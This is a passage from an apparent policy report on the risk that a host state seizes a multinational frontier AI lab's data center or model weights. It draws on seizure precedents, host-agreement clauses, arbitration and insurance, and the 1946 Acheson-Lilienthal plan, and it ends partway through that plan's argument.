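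OneWeb still recovered quickly, mainly because it could build more satellites and buy other launches; compensation contributed little. RussianSpaceWeb's *Russia's love-hate relationship with OneWeb* lists five launches on Indian and SpaceX rockets between October 2022 and March 2023, which completed the network. In 2020 the company had planned to finish by the end of 2022, so the seizure delayed it by about three months. This is the best outcome for an owner in the six cases.

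### Russian reserves at Euroclear

Euroclear, a company in Brussels, holds securities for banks and governments around the world. On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned transactions with the Russian central bank, which held most of its European reserves at Euroclear. Russia still owns the assets but can't use or move them. Euroclear invests the cash from bonds that have matured.

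Euroclear held €204 billion of frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to its accounts as reported in Мамаев (2026), *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*. These assets earned €6.9 billion in interest in 2024, €5 billion in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About €8 billion has gone to the European Commission. Under EU rules, Euroclear does not owe the interest to Russia, and since 2024 most of the net profit has gone to help Ukraine. The EU has thus taken much of the income from the assets without taking ownership of them, and a host might similarly use a joint lab's model without claiming to own it.

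European governments have been more careful with the assets themselves. In December 2025 they extended the freeze indefinitely but dropped a plan to lend the money to Ukraine, and borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. Belgium had resisted the plan because it feared having to repay Russia if the courts found the loan unlawful. Euroclear's other clients also had to trust that their own assets were safe there. Euroclear's chief executive warned in November 2026 that transferring about €185 billion, more than 80% of its balance sheet, could bankrupt the company (Москва 24, *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ*, 2026).

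Russia's central bank is claiming about €200 billion from Euroclear and has gone to court in both Moscow and the EU. In September 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik International's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), it challenged an EU regulation that prevents it from recovering the money. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that in November the bank's lawyers told a Brussels court that the EU had changed this regulation over the summer to suit Euroclear. They asked the court to send a bailiff to seize documents that might prove it. Whatever the courts decide, the complaint points to a weakness of legal protection, since a host that makes the laws can change them during the dispute.

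### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions, such as moving equipment or know-how abroad, for up to a year. The government said it feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was moving both to China. A day earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its trade blacklist, which included Wingtech.

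Separately, Nexperia's own managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. In early October the court suspended Zhang and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator it appointed. Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer vote them.

The Netherlands now controlled the head office and had authority over the European factories, but Nexperia packaged about 70% of its finished chips in China. On October 4 China banned exports from its plants there, and within weeks carmakers were warning of stoppages. The minister suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it. The court measures stayed in force, and the company split in practice, with the Dutch and Chinese sides fighting over supplies and payments.

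A year later each side was still using its own courts. According to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a court in Dongguan granted Wingtech's request to freeze about 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and its affiliate ITEC, as well as Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia told Tom's Hardware that its daily business would not suffer (*Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

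On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber issued further measures that forbade Wingtech to interfere in daily operations and required it to withdraw certain claims in China, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). The penalties for disobeying can reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

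The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) adds that the officials deny planning to divide the company, though Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations. Wingtech has received no compensation, and its shares lost more than 70% of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

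### Did the takers manage to run what they took?

Egypt, France and the Russian airlines were all able to operate the assets they seized. Egypt could hire canal pilots, and Russia could buy aircraft parts through third countries at a higher price. Seizing an asset worked less well when it was only one part of a system and the new owner couldn't get the other parts. Satellites are useless without the network that controls them, and Nexperia's Dutch factories depended on packaging plants in China.

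Chips in a data center look more like the aircraft, since a host could keep them running for years, while weights that the host can't decrypt would be more like the satellites. So dependence on outside supplies probably doesn't matter much to a host unless it is very hard to work around and causes problems within weeks.

Dependence on other countries did not stop any of these states from taking control of the asset. Egypt went ahead despite needing foreign pilots, as did Russia despite needing foreign parts. The Netherlands gave up part of its control, but only after the Chinese export ban had begun to hurt carmakers. The Dutch government may not have foreseen how strongly China would react. If so, members of a joint lab should make the host's dependence clear to it before any seizure. These cases can't show how often dependence deters seizure, though, because they include only states that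 went ahead.

After a seizure, the owners or their governments often looked for assets of the other side to hold in return. Britain froze Egypt's sterling, Arianespace kept Russian rocket parts, and a Chinese court froze Nexperia's assets. These counter-seizures sometimes helped in negotiations but rarely restored the owner's use of the original asset.

### When the money came

The Suez shareholders waited two years for an agreement and were due instalments for more than five years after that. Iran waited seven years for its first payment. AerCap received its first large settlement after 18 months, but much of the insurance money is still in dispute more than four years after the loss. Wingtech and the Russian central bank have received nothing.

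Late payment with interest can be tolerable for the owners of a seized mine or canal, but it is much worse for a frontier lab. If members received the full price of their data center after two years, they could buy the same computing capacity again, probably for less, but it would by then be far behind the frontier. They would also have had no model of their own during the period when having one mattered most.

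Compensation deters a host only if the host expects to pay it. Western insurers paid much of the compensation for the aircraft, and that part cost Russia nothing. Egypt and Russia did pay when they wanted something in return, such as loans or clear title, which suggests that the lab's members should keep something the host will still need after a seizure.

### Law-abiding states seize too

France, Belgium and the Netherlands have independent courts and good reputations among investors, but each allowed or ordered measures that deprived a foreign owner of its asset for more than a year. They acted more cautiously than Egypt did, keeping the owner's title intact, giving reasons that a court could examine and, in the Dutch case, partly reversing course. An owner has a better chance of eventually getting something back from such a state, but it may lose the use of the asset just as quickly.

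Democracies have gone further in wartime. In August 1914 Britain took two battleships that its shipyards were completing for the Ottoman Empire, which had largely paid for them. In 1917 the United States requisitioned ships that American yards were building for customers in neutral Norway. An international tribunal awarded Norway about $12 million in 1922.

The American atomic bomb project is a closer parallel to a joint lab. Britain shared its early research and sent scientists to work on the bomb, and in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 the two countries promised to cooperate. Less than a year after the war, Congress shut out its close ally with an ordinary law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement. The United States kept the factories, the material and the bombs. British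 scientists went home with what they had learned, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

### How rare seizures are

All six cases were included because a seizure happened, so they are little help in estimating how likely one is. The best-known counts of expropriation cover private foreign companies in developing countries. Stephen Kobrin, in *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), found 511 acts of forced divestment between 1960 and 1976, or about 30 a year, affecting 1,535 companies in 76 countries. Michael Minor's *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy* (1994) extended the count, which peaked at 83 acts in 1975 and then fell sharply, with none from 1987 to 1992. Christopher Hajzler (2012) found that expropriation returned in the following years, especially in oil and mining, but remained far below its 1970s level.

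These counts would miss most of the cases above even if they covered all years and countries, because a freeze or an export ban usually leaves the owner with legal title. They also leave out France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which are not developing countries. The fall in formal expropriation therefore doesn't prove that foreign assets have become safer, since states may have moved to other measures.

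Shared scientific facilities have a much better record. No host has seized CERN since its founding in 1954. In 1971 Chile nationalized the copper mines of American companies but left alone the European Southern Observatory, which several European states had built in the Chilean desert. Chile had much more to gain from seizing the copper than from seizing the telescopes, which would have been worth little without the astronomers.

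CERN, the observatory in Chile, five other large European research facilities and the uranium enrichment company Urenco have operated for a combined total of about 400 years without a host seizing any of them. When an event has never happened in n trials, statisticians often use 3/n as an upper limit for its probability, with 95% confidence. Treating each year as a trial gives a rough upper limit of 3/400, or 0.75% a year, which adds up to about 7% over ten years. The true risk for such facilities is probably much lower.

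The risk could easily be higher for a joint lab. The calculation treats every year the same, but nearly all of these years were peaceful ones in friendly countries, and most of the facilities had little that a host would want for itself. Urenco is the most reassuring case, because enriched uranium is valuable to a state, yet no host has seized its British and Dutch plants, which date from the 1970s, or its German plant, which began operating in 1985. But Urenco's three founding states were allies throughout, and each eventually had a plant on its own soil.

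## Choosing a host country and binding it by agreement

Few joint labs would have Urenco's advantages. Most of the countries that can build a frontier data center fastest have strong AI ambitions of their own, while those with the least reason to seize one tend to be small, short of electricity and easy for a larger state to pressure. Members can offset some of a host's weaknesses with a host agreement, a treaty that sets out what the host's authorities may do at the site.

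### What a site needs

Electricity supply matters most at the start, because it determines when the site can open. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries and found that delay hurts a project more than high electricity prices, taxes or wages do. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost and sells for similar prices everywhere. Even doubling electricity prices would cost a US site less than opening a year late. The members of a joint lab can therefore ignore most cost differences between hosts and concentrate on time and risk.

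The same study estimates that a typical project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early land permitting, and individual projects vary a lot.

The site also needs network links. Sending out a copy of the weights takes little capacity, but the members should want several routes that the host or an enemy can't cut all at once. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that damage to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted roughly a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

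The other criteria concern how the host would behave in a crisis. A host with its own frontier AI program has a reason to seize the site and engineers who could run it. A host allied with all the other members has more to lose from a seizure, but a host allied with just one of them may act on that member's behalf. The host must also be able to defend the site and refuse a stronger state's demands for access.

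The table applies these criteria to one example of each kind of host. The second row roughly compares a country's average electricity use with the demand of a site as big as Colossus 2, which would draw 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts with cooling.

| | Leading AI power (United States) | Neutral European state (Switzerland) | Small trading state (Singapore) | Gulf state (UAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to power | 24 months | Probably long | Probably long | 22 months before the Iran war |
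| Share of national electricity | Under 1% | About a quarter | About a quarter | About a tenth |
| Network links | Excellent | Good, all through neighbors | Excellent, mostly undersea | Good, through contested waters |
| Own frontier AI ambitions | Very high | Low | Moderate | High |
| Alliances | Leads its own | None | No formal ally, close US ties | US partner that also deals with China |
| Defense of the site | Strong | Fair, with friendly neighbors | Strong for its size, no depth | Strong air defenses, within Iran's range |
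| Resistance to pressure | High | Limited | Limited | Moderate |

The United States is the best place to build, but it also poses the greatest seizure risk. No other state could easily attack the site or force Washington to hand it over, so the site would be very well protected from everyone except the host. The US government would also have the leverage of an operator and a supplier, through American companies and export rules.

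Switzerland would have much less use for a seized lab, but it would struggle to power one. CERN draws about 200 MW at its peak, mostly from the French grid, and the computing hardware alone at New Carlisle needs more than five times as much. Singapore has the same problem. Its government stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022 because of their power use, and in 2024 it allowed for at least 300 MW more, about a quarter of what Colossus 2's hardware draws. Nearly all of Singapore's electricity comes from imported gas, so gas suppliers could also put pressure on the site.

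The UAE builds quickly partly because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, but those officials could also have the utilities cut a project off. The Gulf states also want AI capacity of their own and, according to CSIS, continue to hedge between the United States and China. That makes it hard to predict whose side a Gulf host would take in a dispute among the members.

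### Who has proposed a neutral site

The best-known proposal is *A Politically Neutral Hub for Basic AI Research* (2019), by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH Zurich. It suggests Switzerland as the host and CERN as the model. Belfield cites Fischer and Wenger when discussing where to put an American-led allied project, but gives a more practical reason for choosing a site: "A nearby international city could enable scientific collaborations", as Geneva does for CERN.

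CERN's founders chose Switzerland to keep the lab neutral and open to scientists from many countries, according to Swissinfo. The European Union's plan for a "CERN for AI" uses the name but does not share that aim. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the plan was normally aimed at EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic, so Switzerland may have no part in it.

Switzerland's International Computing and AI Network (ICAIN) pools computing power, data and talent for work on climate, agriculture, health and humanitarian aid, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. ICAIN is decentralized and doesn't train frontier models, so a host country would gain little by seizing the part on its territory.

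AI companies are expanding in Singapore without any treaty. Fortune (2026) reports that American and Chinese firms are both opening offices there. OpenAI has committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about $234 million) and announced its first applied AI lab outside the United States. A businessman told Fortune that researchers at some of his Chinese customers can't leave China without telling the government, which makes a Singapore office with local staff a necessity. But firms might open a sales office or place a research team in Singapore without trusting it with frontier weights.

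Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise the United States to spread its data centers among "geopolitically dependable allies", which is almost the opposite of choosing a neutral host. Both views can be right because they suit different projects. If every member belongs to the same alliance, a neutral host is just a country with fewer ties to them. But rivals such as the United States and China would not accept each other's allies as hosts, so a neutral state may be the only one they can agree on.

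### How far neutrality protects a site

A small neutral host has less use for a frontier model because it has few engineers who could improve the model and no large military to use it. Its economy also depends on trade with the countries it would be taking the model from. In the inequality for when seizure is worthwhile, the value of sole control (V) is therefore low, while lost cooperation (B) and retaliation (R) are large for the size of its economy. V is still above zero because the host could sell the weights to a larger state.

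The larger state could also threaten instead of paying. If C is the harm that it would do to a host that refuses, the host gives in when

p × V + C > B + r × R

Suppose sole control is worth only $10 billion to a small host, and the other invented figures are the same as in the calm year: a 70% chance of success and an expected loss of $73 billion. The host's expected gain from a seizure is then $7 billion before losses, so a threat would have to exceed $66 billion to make seizure worthwhile. That is about 7% of what Switzerland produces in a year.

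Threats on roughly that scale do occur. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods. In November it agreed to cut the rate to 15%, after Swiss companies had promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. That dispute was about trade, but the same pressure would work in a dispute over a data center.

Switzerland, though neutral, has also given up confidential bank data under foreign pressure. In 2009, when UBS faced criminal charges in the United States for helping Americans evade tax, the Swiss authorities let the bank hand over client names despite the country's bank secrecy law. Later that year the government agreed to provide data on about 4,450 accounts.

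Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is an even less comfortable precedent. Its customers included more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and weakened the machines it sold. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known of this since 1993. The equivalent for a joint lab is the secret-copying case, in which the neutral host takes nothing by force and the members keep funding the lab.

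Neutrality offers even less protection in a war. At the start of 1940, the only plant in the world making large amounts of heavy water, a material used in nuclear research, was in neutral Norway. In March, French agents persuaded the company that ran it to give them its whole stock, and flew it out. Germany invaded in April, mainly for other reasons, and soon held the plant. Members of a joint lab might likewise get the model weights out of a host country, but not the data center.

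A neutral host is less likely to seize the site on its own initiative, but the site is more exposed to pressure from stronger states. A neutral host works best if the states most able to coerce it are all members, because each then has reason to stop the others. A group of mid-sized economies that built its lab in Switzerland would lack this protection, because neither the United States nor China would be a member.

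### The drone strikes of March 1, 2026

During the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power cuts, according to Brookings. Fire suppression systems also caused water damage.

The attacks on the sites came from Iran, not the hosts. Iran targeted the sites because of their links to the United States, so a joint lab with American members could become a target even if its host stayed out of a war. Brookings points out that a host can't guarantee a data center's physical safety in a negotiated agreement. Reinforced buildings, underground halls and air defenses help, but they may not hold up against long attacks by cheap drones, and the power supply outside the fence is also exposed.

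Opinions differ on how much the strikes mattered. Winston Ma, a law professor at New York University, argued in a Semafor column that the Gulf's AI infrastructure had passed its first major test. He wrote that the strikes hit only three of the region's 233 data centers and that operators rerouted the work to other sites. He added that Gulf air defenses had shot down more than three times as many missiles and drones as Iran had fired at Israel.

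That is much less reassuring for a joint lab than for ordinary cloud customers, whose work can move to another building. If the lab has only one or two training clusters, it doesn't help that 230 other data centers are still working.

Building plans mostly survived the strikes. A week later, Brookfield Asset Management confirmed a $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and the UAE government said there was "no change" to its investment plans. But the war made building harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah and that some developers changed their rules on working in person. Iran's military also publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the UAE.

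The study estimates that before the war, a data center in the UAE was worth about 3.5% more over its life than one in the United States. If the war delays construction by six months, raises the cost of everything except computing equipment by 10% and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost, the UAE falls 1.7% behind. With a one-year delay, a 20% increase and a 1% premium, it falls 7.8% behind and drops to sixth of the ten countries. The authors call these estimates highly uncertain. Even the worse case covers only delay and higher costs, not the destruction of the site.

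### The price of a slower and safer place

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value over a twelve-year life. Most of this is delayed or lost revenue. If the cost rises in proportion to size, a year's delay for a site as large as Colossus 2 would cost nearly $7 billion.

The members can weigh the delay against the risk of seizure it avoids. A seizure on opening day would destroy all of the site's value to them, and one near the end of its life almost none, so we can suppose it destroys half on average. A year's delay is then worth accepting if it lowers the chance of seizure by about 11 percentage points over twelve years, or a little under one point a year. Judging by the record of shared research facilities, the risk is probably at most 0.75% a year, so for another CERN the delay would not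 be worth it. But if the members think a frontier lab faces a risk of 3% a year in the faster country and 1% in the slower one, choosing the slower country would avoid an expected loss about twice as large as the loss from the delay.

Some safer places would sacrifice less value than that. In the Carnegie ranking, a one-year delay would drop the United States behind Finland, Canada and India, so a data center in any of those three is worth at most about 5.5% less than an American one. Finland and Canada both have cheap power and cool climates, and neither has a frontier program on the American scale. Neither is neutral, and each has a much stronger neighbor, but for a lab whose members are all allies they look better than any of the four examples in the table.

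This calculation treats the site as a commercial investment, but a frontier lab also risks falling behind. At the current pace of growth, a site planned to match the world's largest would have only about 30% of the largest site's capacity by then if it opened a year late. The members could use the extra year to order newer chips and plan a larger site, but they would need the money and electricity for it. A lab racing an outside rival may therefore prefer the faster host and try to bind it by agreement.

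### What existing host agreements contain

CERN signed its host agreement with Switzerland in 1955 (Conseil Fédéral Suisse, 1955), and a separate agreement covers the part of its site in France. The "data embassy" that Estonia set up in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement is closer in technology to a joint AI lab. According to Euronews (2019), it holds terabytes of information on Estonia's citizens so that the state could keep working if it lost its systems at home. A Luxembourg official told Euronews that the innovative part was the data center's immunity.

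Saudi Arabia proposed to offer something similar to many countries at once. Its draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would create three kinds of hub, each of them a data center or a separate part of one:

- A private hub is for the sole use of a foreign government, which runs it under its own law.
- An extended hub has a third-party operator that works under a foreign country's law, and that country guarantees the operator's compliance.
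- A virtual hub belongs to a Saudi-registered provider, but the law and courts of the customers' home country govern their data.

CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds that Saudi Arabia's draft law clearly offers diplomatic-style immunities only to private hubs. A joint lab would want those immunities, but because several governments back it, it would probably need a special agreement. The consultation closed in May 2025, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still lists the law as a draft.

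| | CERN and Switzerland | Estonia and Luxembourg | Saudi private hub (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by officials | Only with the director-general's consent | Only with Estonia's approval, presumed in an emergency | As the two governments agree |
| Requisition | Not allowed | Not allowed | As the two governments agree |
| Foreign staff | May leave, with diplomats' help in a crisis | No personal privileges | As the two governments agree |
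| Exception for host's security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disputes | Three-member tribunal | Three arbitrators, binding decision | As the two governments agree |
| Time to leave | Two years' notice | Two years' notice | 120 days, or longer if the host allows it |

### Inviolability and requisition

Inviolable premises remain the host's territory and subject to its law, though people sometimes imagine them as foreign soil. The host has only promised that its officials will not enter. In the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve the agreement with Estonia, Luxembourg's government stressed that Estonia's data center is not an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply. Estonia therefore has only the protection that the agreement gives.

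The rooms that hold Estonia's data in Luxembourg are "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution", and so are the data. Estonia's equipment is immune from every kind of legal process, and Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own sites. The weakness is that Luxembourg's officials may presume Estonia's approval to enter during a fire or other emergency. A joint lab would need a similar clause to let firefighters in, but its members should limit it to emergency crews and require the lab's own guards to go in with them.

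Switzerland promises CERN immunity from requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other seizure or interference by a public authority. A 2004 treaty among CERN's member states extends this to interference "whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action" (UK government, *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities*, 2007). If legislative action were not covered, a host could get around its promise by passing a new law.

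How well such wording holds up in the host's own courts depends on the host's constitution. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, whereas Dutch courts must set aside a statute that conflicts with a directly binding treaty clause. On this point, the Netherlands would be a better host than the United States, even after the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia.

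All of these CERN promises come with an exception. Under Article 26 of the Swiss agreement, Switzerland keeps the right to take all useful precautions for its security, though it must then contact CERN as soon as circumstances allow and try to agree on how to protect the lab's interests. France kept a similar right in 1972, according to a report to the French Senate (Taittinger, 1972, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*). The exception does little harm at a physics lab that publishes its results, but almost any seizure at a frontier AI lab would be about national security, so the host could claim that the exception covers it.

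Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia has no such exception, which Luxembourg could accept because a room full of Estonian records poses no danger to it. A host would be unwise to give up all its rights over a lab whose models might help people build weapons, and few governments would agree to do so. The members could instead offer a narrow exception that lets the host order a shutdown for a fixed number of days, with inspectors from other members present, but never lets it use the machines or copy anything. The host could still temporarily deny its partners the use of the site.

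### Staff, data and power

Switzerland must help anyone CERN calls to the lab to enter, stay in and leave the country, including member states' delegates, whatever its relations with their governments. In an international crisis, foreign staff and their families get the same help to go home as diplomats do. A joint lab could copy these clauses almost word for word, but they would leave the host's own citizens less protected. CERN's members need not give these repatriation rights to their own nationals, and Swiss staff can still be liable for military service unless they are on an agreed list of exemptions. This matters less if the host's citizens hold few essential jobs.

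Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg gives no privileges to individuals, which makes sense for a server room that needs few staff. It gives data more protection, since Luxembourg may not restrict the site's communications in any way and Estonia may encrypt them. A joint lab could argue that such a clause lets it send the weights abroad, but after the Anthropic order its members should not rely on that argument. They would do better to name the weights in the agreement and have the host grant all necessary export permissions when it signs.

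Neither CERN's Swiss agreement nor the Estonian one guarantees electricity, although Luxembourg must provide the rooms in full working condition. The 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States on the UN headquarters in New York could be a better model. If public services such as electricity fail, American authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies. The UN needs only enough power for some office buildings, but in Switzerland or Singapore, the same promise to a frontier lab would mean supplying it with power equal to a quarter of the country's demand during a shortage, perhaps while homes had none. The host could not credibly promise that, so the lab would need its own power plant and a store of fuel on site.

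### Ending the agreement

A host can lawfully end its agreement by giving notice. Switzerland and CERN can each end theirs with two years' notice if talks on revising it fail. Bringing a new data center into operation in the United States takes roughly two years, so a joint lab with the same terms could move there without a long gap if its members started building at once. In Germany, they would still be building a year and a half after the notice period ended.

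The Saudi draft is much weaker. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement "to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty" (quoted in Reed Smith, 2025), or if the two countries no longer had diplomatic relations. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* explains that the protections would then normally last another 120 days to let users move their data. That is enough time to copy model weights but not to move a frontier data center.

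Afterwards, the Estonian agreement allows Luxembourg to hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's representative. If Luxembourg can't identify one, it must keep protecting them as its own archives until a legal representative appears. For a joint lab, such a clause could matter after a coup or a disputed election in a member state.

### Taking the host to arbitration

If the host breaks its promise, the members can demand arbitration by a panel that the two sides choose. Estonia and Luxembourg would each name one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third from another country. If the panel is incomplete after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill the vacancies. CERN's 2004 protocol has a similar rule for a state that refuses to name its arbitrator. The 1955 Swiss agreement has one only for a disagreement about the chairman, so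 a host with the same text might block the tribunal by never naming anyone. The Swiss agreement does require the two sides to set up the tribunal as soon as it takes effect, which would save months in a crisis if they had done so.

Even a fast ruling may not help. In November 1979 Iranian militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran and took hostages, and Iran's government supported them. On December 15, 16 days after the United States brought the case, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to return the embassy and free the hostages. Iran ignored the order and held the last 52 hostages until January 1981.

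A joint lab's legal form affects where it can bring a claim against its host. An international organization like CERN depends mainly on the tribunal in its host agreement. A company like Urenco may also be able to use an investment treaty, which lets a foreign investor sue the host state directly. Many of these cases go to ICSID, an arbitration center at the World Bank. ICSID is open to state-owned companies as long as they act as businesses and not as agents of a government, and a host would surely argue that a frontier AI lab fails this test. When Saudi Arabia joined ICSID, it reserved the right to keep disputes about acts of sovereignty out of ICSID arbitration. The EU's highest court has largely stopped investors from one member state from suing another under investment treaties.

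### What the host would owe

Under most investment treaties, a state may expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it doesn't discriminate, follows a fair procedure and pays compensation. Compensation must usually be "prompt, adequate and effective", a formula US Secretary of State Cordell Hull used in 1938 in a dispute over land Mexico had taken from Americans. "Adequate" normally means the fair market value just before the taking, and "effective" means in money the owner can use.

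A state that breaks these conditions, or a specific promise not to expropriate, owes more. In the 1928 *Chorzów Factory* case, over a factory Poland had taken from German companies, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". In principle, the state must return the property or else pay what it would be worth had it never been taken. A joint lab with a good host agreement could claim under this stricter rule.

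If the host seized the site, the chips and buildings would be easy enough to value, but unreleased frontier weights and a lead over rivals have no market price. The host and the members could argue about compensation for years. The members can avoid some of this by writing a formula into the agreement, such as the full cost of a replacement site that is state of the art on the day of payment, plus a fixed sum for the weights.

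### Collecting the money

The Yukos case, which produced the largest arbitration award ever made, shows how much can go wrong after a claimant wins. From 2003 on, Russia imposed enormous tax demands on Yukos, once the country's biggest oil company, and sold off its main assets, most of which ended up with the state company Rosneft. The former majority owners began arbitration in 2005. In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague valued their losses at $66.7 billion, reduced that by a quarter because of Yukos's own tax conduct, and ordered Russia to pay $50 billion.

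Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts. A district court annulled it in 2016, an appeals court restored it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then the debt had grown with interest to more than $65 billion, and Russia had paid none of it. The owners had spent years searching for Russian property in other countries, including the rights to vodka brands.

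A creditor that wins an arbitration award against a state still has to find property it can seize, because the award doesn't cancel the state's immunity. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to recognize foreign arbitration awards. Once a court recognizes the award, the creditor can usually seize property that the state uses for business, but not its embassies, its warships or, in most countries, its central bank's reserves. A large trading state has plenty of commercial property abroad, though much of it belongs to separate state companies that aren't automatically liable for the state's debts.

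Americans who had lost property in Iran's revolution did much better. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. Under the settlement of January 1981, $1 billion of that went into an account to pay the awards of a new tribunal, and Iran had to replenish the account when it ran low. American claimants received more than $2 billion in all. They got paid because Iran no longer controlled the money when the tribunal started work. A joint lab could arrange similar protection by having the host place a deposit in a third country before construction begins.

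### Political risk insurance

Investors can also buy insurance against expropriation and war from private insurers or from public bodies such as the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) and the US International Development Finance Corporation. When a public insurer pays a claim, it takes over the investor's case against the host, and the host may be more reluctant to fight the World Bank or the US government than a private company. That backing adds little for a joint lab, because its members are already governments. MIGA also covers only investments in developing countries, so it couldn't insure a site in Switzerland.

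The amount of insurance available is also small. The US agency has advertised cover of up to $1 billion for a single project, about 2% of the cost of Colossus 2. Private cover gets scarce when people most want it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that after the Iran war began, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, and insurers reduced the amounts they would cover. At that price, full cover for a $40 billion site would cost $2 billion, if insurers were willing to provide that much.

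Expropriation policies also tend to pay only after the owner has been without the property for some months, often six to twelve. Members who do buy insurance should take expropriation and war cover from the same insurers. The aircraft lessors had separate policies and spent years in court over which applied.

### Why money is a weak remedy

Suppose all of this worked perfectly, and the host knew it would have to repay the full $30 billion the partners spent on the site in the earlier example. In the calm year this changes nothing, because the host already has no reason to seize. In the crisis, the host's expected loss rises from $53 billion to $83 billion, but it still expects to gain $161 billion. To deter the host with a deposit alone, the members would have to require one of more than $108 billion, almost three times what the site cost.

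The payment also would not restore the partners' place at the frontier, or their assurance that no state has such a model to itself. If the model gives the host a lasting military or economic lead, the host may be able to dictate the terms of any settlement, including whether it pays.

A host agreement is still worth having for cases where the host is tempted to break it but unsure. Clear wording makes it harder for the host to pretend that a requisition or an export ban is routine. It also helps the other members agree that the host has broken the agreement and retaliate together. Officials, judges and engineers in the host country can cite the agreement as a legal reason to refuse or at least delay an order. In a country with independent courts, a delay of a few days might give the other members time to use whatever technical safeguards they have.

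## Dividing the computing capacity among members

The members can divide the data centers among their countries so that no state gets a lead by seizing the ones on its territory. Treaties and compensation do little to deter a host that expects sole control of the model to decide a war, but dividing the data centers reduces what that host would gain. This approach is called strategic balance, and the idea comes from a 1946 plan for the international control of atomic energy.

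### The 1946 plan for atomic plants

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how an international body could control the technology. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own and run every dangerous plant in the world, such as those that separate uranium or make plutonium, and leave safer work to governments and companies. The proposal is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the State Department committee that oversaw the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired them.

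The Authority's plants would have to stand on some state's territory, so the consultants planned for a seizure. Their argument in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had five steps:

1. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it could be "little more than a token".
2. In 1946 the main American plants and the bomb laboratory were all in the United States. Other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programs of their own.
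3. If the Authority ran similar plants in several countries, a state that seized those on its soil would leave the others with plants and materials that they could take over too. This was "the real protection".
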